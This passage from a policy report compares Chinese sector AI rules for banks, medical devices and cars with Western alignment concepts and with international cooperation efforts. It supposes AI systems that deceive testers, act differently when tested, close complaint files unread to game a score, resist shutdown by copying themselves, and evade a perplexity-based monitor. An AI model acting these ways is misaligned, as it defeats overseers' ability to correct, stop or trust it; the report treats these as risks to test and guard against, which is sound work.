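It is unclear whether the NFRA has penalised any bank or insurer over an AI model. Its guiding opinions are less than six months old, and a fine would have to be based on an older law or rule. If a model caused careless lending or poor data protection, the NFRA could therefore penalise the bank for that violation, and the published notice, which often describes a violation in a single line, might not mention AI.

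The regulator does punish some failures that matter for AI supervision. In March 2022 its predecessor fined 21 banks a total of 87.6 million yuan over the quality of the data they had reported to it. The fines give banks a reason to take seriously the new duty to report high-risk generative AI. But a bank can report a model accurately even if the model refuses loans to people who should get them.

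Most evidence about practice in finance comes from the banks, and the examples from Bank of China and China Construction Bank don't show how often loan officers reject the model's advice. It is therefore harder to tell in finance than in the other sectors whether a competent person makes the decision.

Harm is also less visible in finance than on the road, because a wrongly refused borrower may never learn that a model was involved. The NFRA could therefore infer little about the fairness of banks' models from a low number of public complaints. Its inspectors could learn more from a blind second review of a few hundred refused applications at each large bank.

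## Where the Chinese concepts match Western alignment concepts and where they differ

Chinese sector regulators and alignment researchers both want AI systems to be tested, explainable, under human control and possible to shut down. The regulators want this mainly because software makes mistakes and someone must be accountable for the results. Alignment researchers also worry that a capable system could pursue a goal nobody gave it and hide this from its testers. Western drug and bank regulators mostly don't address that risk either, so the difference has more to do with product regulation than with China.

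The NFRA's guiding opinions for banks and insurers suit a close comparison because they are recent and cover both language models and agents.

| What the NFRA wants | Chinese wording | Nearest alignment concept | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress tests and adversarial tests | 压力测试, 对抗攻击测试 | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Banks test whether a model works reliably, not how much harm it could do |
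| A person makes the final decision | 人工进行最终决策 | Scalable oversight | The rule settles who decides but doesn't make the model's work easier to check |
| Explainability | 可解释性 | Interpretability | Banks need reasons they can record, while researchers look for goals inside the network |
| Conditions for emergency shutdown | 紧急停用 | Corrigibility | Banks must be ready to stop a model, but the rule doesn't consider one that resists |
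| Conformity with social values | 符合法律法规及社会价值观要求 | Value alignment | The rule covers how banks develop and use AI, not what a model is trying to achieve |

### Words that mislead

*Duiqi* (对齐), the Chinese word for alignment, appears only once in the NFRA's 32 points. Point 11 encourages banks to use AI to extract, represent, merge and align knowledge. Here aligning means recognising that two entries describe the same thing, and it has nothing to do with a model's goals. For example, if one database lists a borrower's employer as "ICBC" and another as "Industrial and Commercial Bank of China", aligning the entries stops the bank from counting two employers.

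A search for *duiqi* can also miss passages that express the idea of alignment in other words. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, quotes a Chinese white paper that attributes some failures of AI agents to 目标函数失配. The glossary translates this as "objective-function misalignment", but the Chinese word it translates as "misalignment" is *shipei* (失配), which means "mismatch".

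*Zizhu kekong*, "independently controllable", is about supply. The NFRA applies it to computing power in point 12 and to the supply chain in point 19. A Chinese model running on Chinese chips could meet this requirement and still mislead a bank's auditors.

Control over supply can still make oversight easier. A bank that runs a model on its own machines can keep old versions, study the model's internal computations and cut off its access to other systems. If the bank instead sends its loan files to a vendor's server, it may be unable to do the first two. But these abilities depend on where the model runs and who holds the model's files, not on which country produced it.

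The hardest term to match is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". The legal scholar Li Qiang, who wrote the Tsinghua entry in December 2025, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate as people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, this definition is much broader than what alignment researchers usually mean. For example, a nodule detector that keeps missing 6 mm nodules would count as out of control, even though any radiologist can switch it off.

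China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a cross-sector document from 2025, also uses *shikong* for knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might get this knowledge from an AI system. This is misuse by people.

The NFRA uses the word once, without defining it, in point 25's list of security risks from agents. The word could cover an agent that deliberately evades control, but nothing else in the 32 points suggests that the NFRA meant this.

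### Testing for performance and for danger

Under point 4, banks should evaluate a model's basic abilities, how well it supports financial business, and whether it is safe and reliable. This treats ability as a merit, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the same ability could cause harm. For example, a bank choosing a model for its claims agent might prefer one that writes excellent code. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether that model could find a flaw in the payment system and use it to approve claims above its limit.

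Such a test is useful when a hospital or bank builds on a general-purpose model that has many abilities the buyer never asked for, but it would be pointless for a nodule detector, which can only mark spots on a scan. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, acknowledges in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI safety testing is getting harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

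The English word "validation" can also cause confusion, because two engineers could agree that a system needs it but have different tests in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, groups validation with specification, under the heading of defining a system's purpose. It uses "verification" for assessing whether a system works as specified, and lists loss-of-control risk assessment separately. Much of what a Chinese device maker does to validate a detector would therefore count as verification in that agenda.

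None of the NFRA's 32 points mentions a model that deceives its testers or pursues goals of its own. Medicine and vehicles are harder to be certain about because the requirements are scattered across dozens of guidelines and standards, but the main requirements for nodule detectors and cars deal with errors, faults and inattentive people.

Regulators do take deception by people seriously. Chinese device reviewers tell makers not to select scans that improve their results, and the courts punished the man who used an accessory to fool his car's driver monitoring. Product regulators outside China have even dealt with software that recognises a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Engineers programmed those cars to cheat, whereas alignment researchers worry that a model could learn to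 do so in training, which would also mislead a regulator who sees only the test results.

A bank could look for this behaviour fairly cheaply by giving its loan model 1,000 files marked as a test and sending 1,000 similar files through the live system. If the model recommended refusing 20% of the test files and 26% of the live ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in a thousand tries. The bank would then have to rule out innocent causes, such as differently worded instructions. Equal refusal rates would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both sets as tests.

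### Making decisions and being able to check them

The NFRA's rule on final decisions applies to high-risk models that are not explainable enough. A bank therefore relies most on a loan officer's judgment when neither the bank nor the officer understands the model well. Scalable oversight is meant for this situation, because its methods make the work easier to check. For instance, a second model could link every figure in a loan recommendation to its source line in the bank statement, so that the officer could check five figures in a couple of minutes without reading sixty pages. The opinions allow this but do not require it.

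A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two models catches 90% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one error in 100 gets past both. If they have the same blind spots, perhaps because they share a base model, ten in 100 still get past both.

"Final decision" can also mean two things. For a loan officer, it is the decision on one application. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Framework 2.0 calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep final decision-making authority. This is closer to authority over the whole system. A bank could have an officer sign every refusal and still have no quick way to stop the model.

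Li Qiang's glossary entry borrows a distinction from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. Under the "overall control" test, the state must support the group and help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The "effective control" test requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. By analogy, a loan officer who decides each application has something like effective control, while a bank that sets an AI agent's limits, monitors it and can shut it down has overall control.

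Effective control is impractical when an agent takes 10,000 steps a day, because a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each step would need more than 80 hours to check one day's work. For agents, the NFRA's rules on access limits and monitoring are therefore more promising than its rule on final decisions.

### Explanations for assigning blame and for finding hidden goals

The NFRA wants explainable models partly so that a bank can trace a failure to someone. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, applies similar reasoning to much larger disasters. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for the worst that AI could do. Because it is hard to assign responsibility after an accident, Weng proposes making algorithms, data flows and human-machine interaction more transparent. For prevention, Weng relies on safety thresholds, worst-case planning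 and backup systems.

Interpretability researchers want to find faults in a model before they cause an accident. Suppose an insurer rewards a claims agent for reducing complaints, and the agent learns to close complaint files unread. To assign blame, the insurer needs a log of which agent closed each file and who gave it access. A researcher trying to discover the agent's goal might look for activity in its network that predicts a complaint, then alter that activity and see whether the agent stops closing files. This could explain why thousands of files were closed, but researchers can't yet do it reliably for large models.

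The insurer's records could still help them, because Point 22 requires institutions to keep the reasoning path (推理路径) behind key decisions. For a language model, this could include the text it generates before answering. A line such as "close the file before the customer objects" would be a strong warning. Finding no such line proves little, since the text may not match the computation that produced the decision.

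### Stopping a system and a system that lets itself be stopped

Emergency shutdown, which point 17 covers, depends partly on the organisation. Corrigibility depends on whether the system itself accepts the order.

The distinction matters little for a credit-scoring model, which does nothing after the bank disconnects it, but it matters more for an agent that can write code and use other computers. If such an agent has copied its task to a second server, turning off the first server won't stop the agent. The bank can reduce this danger by keeping the agent's passwords and payment rights in a separate system that the agent can't alter. The bank can then stop the payments by withdrawing them, wherever the agent is running.

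Banks could also test corrigibility in a drill. They would give the agent a long task in a closed copy of their systems, let it learn that a shutdown was coming, and check whether it hurried, hid work or changed its own permissions. The drill would fit well under Point 26, which already requires banks to analyse and plan for disruptions to their AI systems, but the NFRA does not require one.

### "Social values" and value alignment

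Point 23 of the opinions requires banks to develop and use AI in line with the law and with social values, which it does not define. Most of its detail is about discrimination. Banks should assess effects on particular groups, remove biased samples and justify any use of protected characteristics. In the CAC's rules on public chatbots, by contrast, "core socialist values" include political limits on content. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far.

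Value alignment, by contrast, aims to make a system pursue what people value, including in situations its designers did not foresee. An AI claims agent could satisfy most of point 23 by treating every group equally and producing no forbidden content, yet still be badly misaligned because it closes complaints unread to improve its score.

Chinese and Western models both reflect values that somebody chose. Western companies decide what their models should refuse to do, and people disagree with those choices. The two systems differ most importantly in who decides, with Chinese regulators writing political limits into binding rules and Western companies having more freedom to set their own.

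### What Western sector regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. On the paper's page, the agency stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy.

In a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the FDA suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while telling a patient how to adjust insulin ranks high, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that functions for patients may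 need stricter controls than those for doctors, because patients are less able to spot errors.

Makers would then test a device roughly as medicine tests doctors, first with benchmarks and then in increasingly realistic clinical settings. This could help Chinese reviewers assess a model that can answer almost any question. They could score it on dosing, follow-up questions and whether it refers patients when it should, without a complete list of correct answers.

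The FDA proposes ten groups of benchmark tests. They cover resistance to manipulative prompts, false confidence and performance for different groups of patients. An agent would need human checkpoints before taking irreversible actions. None of the ten groups covers whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

One of the proposed clinical methods, "shadow deployment", might catch such a model anyway. The device receives real patients' data, and the maker records its outputs but keeps them out of the patients' care. This would be harder for a model to recognise as a test than a set of exam questions. The method also catches ordinary errors, so a regulator could adopt it without believing that models deceive anyone.

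The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a device goes on sale. This idea is closer to scalable oversight than anything in the NFRA's opinions. Innolitics, which sells its services to device makers, is enthusiastic about accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This approach could work for frequent, visible errors. It is much riskier for rare, fatal errors, which monitoring might detect only after patients had died.

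The maker of a generative AI medical device would have to evaluate the finished device and not only the foundation model behind it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could voluntarily send the FDA information about the underlying model. The FDA's approach makes sense for a device with a narrow purpose, but a foundation model's dangerous abilities could go unnoticed if they don't appear in the device's tests.

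Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the version the European Commission publishes, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

The Chinese rules for loan officers do not mention automation bias, which is a weakness. But a warning about it may achieve little if the officer has three minutes for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias.

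Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars mostly remain under their own sector's law, as in China. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the laws for such products are expected to include matching requirements "in due course".

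To guard against unreliable models, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance in 2011 that called for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people without a stake in a model should criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority included independent validation in its 2023 principles. The NFRA requires a risk committee's approval and regular audits, but its 32 points do not explicitly include validation by people independent of the model's developers.

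| Question | NFRA opinions | FDA discussion paper | EU Article 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal status | In effect, but no penalties of their own | For discussion only | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Can a person step in? | Yes, in high-risk uses | Yes, before an agent's irreversible actions | Yes, including by stopping the system |
| Is over-reliance covered? | No | Yes, in one group of benchmarks | Yes |
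| Is a model that deceives its testers covered? | No | Not in the ten groups of benchmarks | No |

The last row is the most important for comparing China with the West. Someone who compared the NFRA's opinions only with the work of Western AI laboratories could easily conclude that China doesn't take alignment seriously, but they would conclude the same about the FDA if they compared it only with those laboratories.

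Domestic supply and political content matter much more in the Chinese texts, while the EU deals more directly with over-reliance.

### Loss of control in Chinese policy and research

Chinese policy documents discuss AI that escapes human control, but mostly outside the sector rules. The main such document is Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025 (Lin Yuchen, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). The standards committee TC260 published it with the national computer emergency centre, under the CAC's guidance. The framework is not binding, and no successor seems to have appeared by December 2026.

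The framework does not rule out that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent, obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. It recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Its principles for trustworthy AI include value alignment (*jiazhi duiqi*, 价值对齐). Chinese regulators therefore know the word "alignment" in this sense, although the NFRA's opinions do not use it that way.

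The framework's account of the danger refers to AI developing self-awareness, which most alignment arguments don't require. A chess program can select moves that capture the queen without being aware of anything. An agent could likewise resist shutdown without self-awareness, because it can't finish its task after being switched off. A developer who tested only for self-awareness could miss this behavior.

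English readers may also overestimate how strict the framework is. In the English text quoted by Tsinghua CISS, developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential loss of control. The Chinese sentence, 开发者定期进行测试 ("developers regularly conduct tests"), has no word for "required".

Sector regulators were supposed to adapt the framework's risk-grading system, which uses three factors: the nature of the application, its scale and the system's level of intelligence. The NFRA's five factors, issued nine months later, cover the first two fairly well, but the closest they come to the third is model complexity, which is a poor substitute. A bond-pricing model may be very complex but unable to do anything else, while a bank can use a highly capable general agent through a simple chat window.

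TC260 also wrote the June 2026 draft guide to AI in healthcare. The committee could therefore apply ideas about loss of control to medicine, for example by asking hospitals to test how their AI agents respond to being stopped.

Some Chinese developers and safety groups use concepts very close to those of Western laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), by a Fudan University team led by Yang Qingfeng, summarises the framework, which separates misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and sets yellow and red lines for acceptable risk.

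Google DeepMind has a similar approach. AGORA's database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes capability thresholds for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. In September 2025, the company announced a third version that covers a wider range of risks (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

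It is fairer to compare these two frameworks with each other than to compare either with a bank rule. In Concordia's terms, the sector rules mainly address accidents. The NFRA also covers some misuse, such as market manipulation, and one systemic risk, namely that many institutions' models will follow the same investment strategy. It says little about loss of control.

Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models lagged behind the US system. This difference is in testing capacity, not in awareness of the risks.

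### Fudan's contract with superintelligence

In a report it presented at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Yang Qingfeng's team goes much further than the sector rules. It argues that existing risk management will fail for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

The team objects to the common assumptions that AI progresses smoothly, that risks fit into neat levels, and that AI is only a tool. It criticizes the EU's AI Act, Concordia's framework and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel includes a member nominated by China, on these grounds. The disagreement therefore doesn't divide by country.

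Parts of the criticism are convincing. A bank grades an application before using it, but an agent can acquire new tools and tasks later. The team's main case is weaker. An American died by suicide in 2025 after becoming attached to Google's Gemini chatbot, and his father sued Google. The team is right that repeated conversations can change a user in ways a one-off test would miss. But Gemini was an existing product, so the case is a better argument for stronger product safety than for a new theory of superintelligence.

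The team wants to replace one-way alignment (对齐) with a two-way contract (共契) between people and AI. In its proposal, software compares how well the running model and a reference model predict each piece of text, adds up the differences, and interrupts the model if the total passes a threshold, which the team treats as a sign of moral conflict. A logic program isolates the contradictory instructions, such as "break down a door to save someone" and "never damage property." A small language model then describes the conflict in plain language, and a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides what to do. Its decision becomes a new rule for the system.

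The team would first prepare rules for sensitive fields such as hospitals and financial supervision. It aims to catch at least 90% of conflicts, but a bank would soon struggle to keep up with the reviews. If a model handled 5,000 loan applications a day and paused on 1% of them, the committee would have to decide 50 cases a day.

The monitoring measures the model's confusion, so a model that confidently pursues the wrong goal may predict text very well and never trigger the alarm. The method could help with genuine conflicts between rules, but it is weak against deception.

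The report is also inconsistent about who has the final say. According to its summary, people will keep the final decision, but a later chapter would give a superintelligent AI a vote equal to a person's when the contract is revised. The argument is that a contract with unequal votes is just a command, and that people would be too weak to enforce commands against a superintelligence. But they would be too weak to enforce a contract either way. Equal voting is also dangerous if software can copy itself, since a million copies might demand a million votes.

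Value alignment gets little attention. A table of ethical issues lists it with privacy, as something engineers can largely solve without threatening the social order. Many Western alignment researchers would consider it the hardest part of the problem.

### Two ways to read the sector rules

A critic could argue that the sector rules miss the main danger. The rules are based on the assumptions that a system's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in use, and that people can stop it when something goes wrong. Both assumptions become less reliable as agents become more capable. Under the AI Plus targets, hospitals and banks may also come to depend on these systems before their regulators have a test for deception.

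A more favourable reading is that the rules build habits and equipment that alignment also needs. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deceptive models, a hospital could act on a warning only if it knew which version it was running, had someone with the authority to switch the model off and could treat patients without it. The rules for banks and cars already call for such records and fallbacks. These take years to set up, and a laboratory can't do that for a hospital or bank.

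The favourable reading fits nodule detectors well and most current cars fairly well, because their worst failures are likely to be errors. The critic's case is stronger for general-purpose agents that can move money, write code or control equipment. A long record of passed tests could even be harmful if a bank relies on it to remove the limits on an agent that has learned to behave well in tests.

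The most useful safeguards don't depend on whether AI systems are likely to deceive people. A reactor's heating cut-off or a cap on an agent's payments protects against a faulty sensor, a hacker's instructions or a goal of the AI's own, as long as the AI can't change it. Regulators could therefore require such limits now for any agent that can cause serious harm.

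## What this means for international cooperation on AI safety

China already works with the United States and Europe on safety rules for AI in cars, banks and medical devices. The car rules have gone furthest. In June 2026 China and the United States both voted for the first global regulation on automated driving, and in November they and five partners asked for permission to develop it further. It is much less certain that such work can lead to cooperation on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

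### Cars: one set of requirements under two treaties

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, writes car rules under two treaties. In June 2026 it approved largely the same technical requirements for automated driving under both, as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Status | Established on 24 June 2026 | Awaiting objections until late January 2027 |
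| Is China a party to the treaty? | Yes, since 2000 | No |
| Are the United States and Canada? | Yes | No |
| Are the EU, Japan and the UK? | Yes | Yes |
| Main effect | Countries that voted for it must consider adopting it at home | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals |

The membership lists come from the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* and the United Nations record for the older treaty. Only the 1998 Agreement can place a duty on China, and that duty is light. Under Article 7.1 of UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), a country that votes for a regulation must submit it to its own rule-making process and try to decide quickly, but it may still decide not to adopt the regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global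 Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, explains that a country that declines then gives WP.29 its reasons in writing. Countries may also set stricter rules.

Twelve parties, including China, the United States, the EU and Russia, voted for the GTR, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. China's representative said the country was willing to implement it. In January, China's delegate had already described its national rule as based on the GTR draft, with more detailed provisions added, according to the same website. That rule, now GB 44721-2026, becomes mandatory in July 2027.

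China will probably impose binding requirements of this kind before the United States does, although both countries voted for the same text. The US regulator is updating voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least July 2027, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation No. 185 matters to China mainly because of trade. Chinese factories exported about 5.9 million vehicles in 2024, according to the country's carmakers' association. A Chinese company that wants to sell an automated car in Europe will need approval there, because a Chinese approval isn't valid under the 1958 Agreement. But the company should be able to reuse much of its safety case, since the technical requirements are so similar.

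The regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. With 60 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections.

Under both texts, an automated car has to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties of manufacturers. They must have an audited safety-management system, use simulators that meet strict credibility standards, put a recorder in every car, keep monitoring their cars on the road, and report how they perform. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the drafters chose a safety case over a single pass mark. Assessors in different countries could therefore still reach different verdicts on the same car.

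MIIT says China played a leading role in this work, according to Yicai Global's *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars*. The claim is fair, but China shared the lead with the United States, the EU, Japan, the UK and Canada. The six jointly asked to start the project in 2024, as GlobalAutoRegs records, and each supplied one of the drafting group's six co-chairs.

### The November proposal

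The same six and Australia submitted a joint request (WP.29-200-31) for the WP.29 session of 17–20 November 2026. They want the drafting group to review the new rules, prepare amendments to both texts and maintain the guidance on interpreting them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives a timetable of at least two rounds of amendments, with the first drafts due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029.

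This is a request for permission to keep working, and it is unclear whether the session granted it. The request is still a sign of cooperation between these governments. China, the United States and Canada are offering to help amend Regulation No. 185, which doesn't apply to any of them, because they want the two texts to stay the same.

The papers GlobalAutoRegs lists for the group's October meeting address several problems that Chinese regulators also face. Japan proposed a way to develop rules for end-to-end driving models, whose decisions are hard to reconstruct after a crash. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety council proposed that a car should hand over control gradually, and take it back if the driver isn't driving safely. That might prevent a driver who wakes up on the motorway and grabs the wheel from swerving, whereas China's draft traffic law deals only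 with who is responsible for the swerve.

China and Europe could disagree over how to approve updates to driving software. In a separate UN group on AI in vehicles, the Netherlands suggested inspecting how a company manages its AI, partly so that the company would not need a new approval for every model update. The June draft of China's standard made the driving software part of each vehicle's approval. If Europe adopted the Dutch idea, a carmaker might release a retrained model in Germany months before it could do so in China. The two sides would have to agree on which updates are large enough to require a new approval, a distinction the NMPA has tried to draw for nodule detectors.

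### Banks: twelve practices and no obligations

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the main economies. China's members are its finance ministry, the PBOC and the NFRA. The US Treasury is also a member.

In its June 2026 consultation, the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. Four cover governance, six cover managing a model from selection to monitoring, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. Comments closed on 22 July. The FSB calls the practices a menu and says they are not an international standard, so even a final version would not oblige China to change anything.

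| Subject | FSB proposal | NFRA opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model that is hard to explain | Use a more explainable one where feasible, or add other controls | In high-risk uses, a person must make the final decision |
| Human oversight | Match it to the risk, autonomy and complexity of the use | Review key decisions that affect customers |
| Outside suppliers | Watch performance, transparency, concentration and continuity | Watch these suppliers, and make the technology "independently controllable" |
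| If a bank does nothing | No consequence | Supervisors are to correct it |

A bank could follow both documents with little trouble on the first two subjects. The FSB's "other controls" could easily include a final decision by a loan officer. The FSB also lets small institutions choose the practices relevant to them, which would partly address Lin's worry about "performative compliance" at small rural banks.

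Suppliers are the harder subject because the Chinese goal of independent control can conflict with the FSB's concern about concentration risk. A bank that runs every model on chips and software from one Chinese company does well on independent control, but one faulty update could stop all its models. Splitting the work among Chinese, American and French suppliers reduces that risk but also reduces independent control. Both documents address supply chain security, but the NFRA also worries about a foreign government cutting off supply, which is reasonable given American controls on chip exports.

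The FSB would be most useful for passing on warnings, since one of its stated aims is to encourage supervisors to share information across borders. If 40 banks in six countries used the same language model, and an update made it falsely report that borrowers had missed payments, the first supervisor to notice could warn the other five. Supervisors would need to know which banks use which model, and the NFRA's reporting duty for high-risk generative AI is a good start towards collecting that information in China.

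### Medical devices and drugs

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has a similar role for devices. The NMPA has sat on its management committee since 2013, alongside the American, European and Japanese regulators, and chaired the forum in 2018. In January 2025 the forum published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, based on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators wrote in 2021.

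The forum's principles are voluntary, but they match Chinese practice well. The forum asks makers to keep training data independent of test data, and Chinese reviewers likewise forbid putting the same scan in both sets. It also asks for clinical data that represent the patients who will use the device, and the Center for Medical Device Evaluation wants scans from hospitals in every part of China for the same reason. The forum also asks makers to test the doctor and the software as a team, as China's sample trial for time-saving software does.

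This agreement is useful because it covers methods as well as terms. An American and a Chinese reviewer who look for duplicate scans when checking a nodule detector are running the same check, whatever each thinks about alignment. Each could use the other's findings without accepting the other's approval. If the Chinese reviewer found that a detector fails on one brand of scanner, the American reviewer could test for the same fault.

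The forum also has a system through which regulators can warn one another about serious device problems. They may have little to share about AI, because they can only report failures they detect. Zhang and Yan identified no safety-related recalls among China's 154 approved AI devices.

China has less influence over AI in drug development. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI used to produce evidence about a drug, from early research to safety monitoring after sale. Under these principles, companies should define exactly what a model is for, match their checks to the risk and document their data. The NMPA was not a partner, so Chinese specialists study the principles as outsiders.

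The American and European regulators' ten principles may matter more than their soft legal status suggests. A Chinese company that wants to sell a cancer drug in America and Europe will follow the two agencies' preferences, and may then carry the same practices into what it submits to the NMPA, China's drug regulator. The NMPA could also work with the two agencies to turn the principles into a common guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes shared technical guidelines for drugs. The NMPA joined the council in 2017, and the American and European regulators are founding members.

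### China's global proposals

China's main diplomatic text on the subject is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Like the domestic AI Plus policy, it is mostly about spreading AI. One of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and calls for risk testing, research on explainability, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. The plan treats the United Nations as the main channel for governance and promises help for developing countries.

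At the same conference, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. The proposal emphasizes access to AI for poorer countries, many of which have had little say in the work of Western safety institutes. A hospital in a country with few radiologists may care more about getting a nodule detector than about whether a frontier model can deceive its testers.

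In its own AI Action Plan, published three days earlier, the United States had promised to export American chips, models and software to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules. Because each government is promoting its own technology and forum, the two are unlikely to agree on frontier safety through a new organisation in Shanghai. The organisation could still be useful for sector rules. For example, a small country's drug regulator could use it to get training in checking a device maker's test data.

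### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The next large step came on 20 September 2026, during trade consultations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), carrying state news agency Xinhua's account, calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

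Five days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The two names mean the same thing, because President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence". But a reader who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence could easily think that Washington had agreed to discuss something much narrower and more alarming than Beijing had.

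The scope of the incident channel is unclear. On 10 November, Bessent described it as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, and said that the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before deployment and keeping them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). These subjects are close to the concerns of alignment researchers. But the official texts do not define "incident", which, read literally, could include a robotaxi crash.

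A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Relations were at least good enough to attempt it, since in mid-November China's foreign ministry called for cooperation on AI governance and said it was in contact with Washington about a possible summit (EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026)).

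### The case for building on sector work

The car rules show that China and the United States can agree on how to judge a system that neither fully understands. A safety case can cover systems other than cars. A developer could use one to argue that an AI agent can't exceed its spending limit, with tests and access records as evidence. If Chinese and American assessors already know how to find flaws in such an argument, they will have less to learn when they meet to discuss frontier models.

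The rule on simulators may apply especially well to language models. Carmakers have to show that a simulator behaves like a real road before its results count. Similarly, AI developers would have to show that a model can't distinguish a test from real use, or at least that it behaves the same way in both. Regulators who already distrust simulators that make cars look safer than they are should find this requirement easy to understand, even if they have never worried about deceptive AI.

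Sharing incident reports is the most practical form of cooperation. Suppose a fault makes an automated car crash into a stopped lorry once every 50 million km. A fleet that drives 10 million km a month would have one such crash about every five months, and its regulator might mistake each one for bad luck. If five countries had fleets of this size running the same software and pooled their reports, they would see about one crash a month and could find the pattern in half a year. Rare failures in a widely used AI agent are hard for a single country to spot for the same reason.

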